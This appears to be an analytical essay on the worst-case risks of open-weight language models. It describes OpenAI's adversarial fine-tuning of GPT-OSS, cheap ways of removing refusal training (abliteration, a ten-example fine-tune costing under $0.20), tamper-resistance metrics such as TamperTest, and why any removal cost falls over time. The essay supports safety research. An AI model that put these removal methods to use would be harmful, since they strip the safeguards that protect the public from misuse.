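Before OpenAI released GPT-OSS in August 2025, its researchers assumed that attackers would remove the safeguards, and tried to build the most dangerous version of the model themselves. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that they trained the model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology they used reinforcement learning with a web browser, and for hacking they used exercises in which the model has to break into a system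 to find hidden text.

The resulting model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had rated below its threshold for high risk. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models. These results contributed to the decision to release GPT-OSS.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the model refusing, so a forced opening that bypasses refusals doesn't undermine it. It should also hold against an attacker who resamples, provided the testers drew enough samples and had a good checker. But the test only measures what OpenAI's researchers managed to extract. Later attackers may have better methods, and OpenAI can't recall the weights if they do.

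Comparison with existing models is also a weak standard over time. If every developer releases a model only slightly more dangerous than the best one available, each release passes the test and the danger keeps growing. Moonshot's aim of not extending the frontier of hacking ability has the same weakness.

Testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed seems to be uncommon. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in public disclosures that developers do this comprehensively, and notes that Meta generally published no figures on dangerous capabilities for its Llama models.

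### When a minimum cost is useful

Under a cost guarantee, an attacker must spend at least some amount C to recover a capability. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this guarantee to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating is useful to an owner whose guards arrive within ten minutes, but no one will interrupt an attacker working on downloaded weights.

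C also has to be the cost of the cheapest method. SEAM may make fine-tuning expensive, but Kuo and colleagues needed only 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to compute the directions for abliteration. For ordinary refusal training, C can be very small even on a hosted model. Wang, Zhu and Wang cite an attack that undid GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. Even the long attack that O'Brien and colleagues ran on filtered models, which took 17 hours on two GPUs, would cost about $100 at $3 per GPU-hour.

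*TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) proposes a way to measure resistance throughout an attack. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, the method multiplies the model's error rate on hazardous biology questions by its accuracy on general ones, then integrates the product over the attack. A model scores well only if it keeps getting the hazardous questions wrong while still answering the general ones correctly.

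TAR scored 0.145, the lowest of 11 models. Its average error rate on hazardous questions was 92%, higher than the 75% expected from guessing, which suggests that the model often failed to give a valid answer. The best of the three defended models used latent adversarial training and scored 0.321, compared with 0.316 for an undefended Llama 3.1 8B. With 100 questions per benchmark, that difference could easily be due to chance.

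A cost guarantee needs a slightly different measure from the integral, because an attacker can save the model at every stage and keep the best version. C is therefore the cost of reaching the first version that is both harmful and capable enough. The attacks in *TamperTest* also stop at 500 steps, and Zloczower and colleagues' results suggest that many defences would look worse if the attacks continued.

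A defence that takes some minimum effort to remove is most useful when delaying attackers is enough. If the danger is that a model can exploit a new software flaw, a defence that takes a month to remove may give the maintainers time to fix it. A delay may also be enough if an equally capable model without the defence will appear soon anyway, since attackers would then have no reason to remove the defence. Even a defence that takes modest effort to remove can stop people who would misuse a model only if it took no effort. Such defences don't help much against a well-funded group seeking a capability that will still be dangerous in ten years.

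C will also fall as computing gets cheaper and attackers find better methods. If C halved every year, an attack that costs $1 million today would cost about $1,000 in ten years. The developer can't strengthen the defence in copies that people have already downloaded.

Sharing altered models weakens the guarantee even faster. On a hosted model, every attacker has to get past the defences separately, and the provider can respond by closing accounts or changing the model. With open weights, one person can pay C and publish the altered model. Other people had already done this with three of the models that Struppek and colleagues tested. Anyone else then has to pay only for the download and a computer to run the model on.
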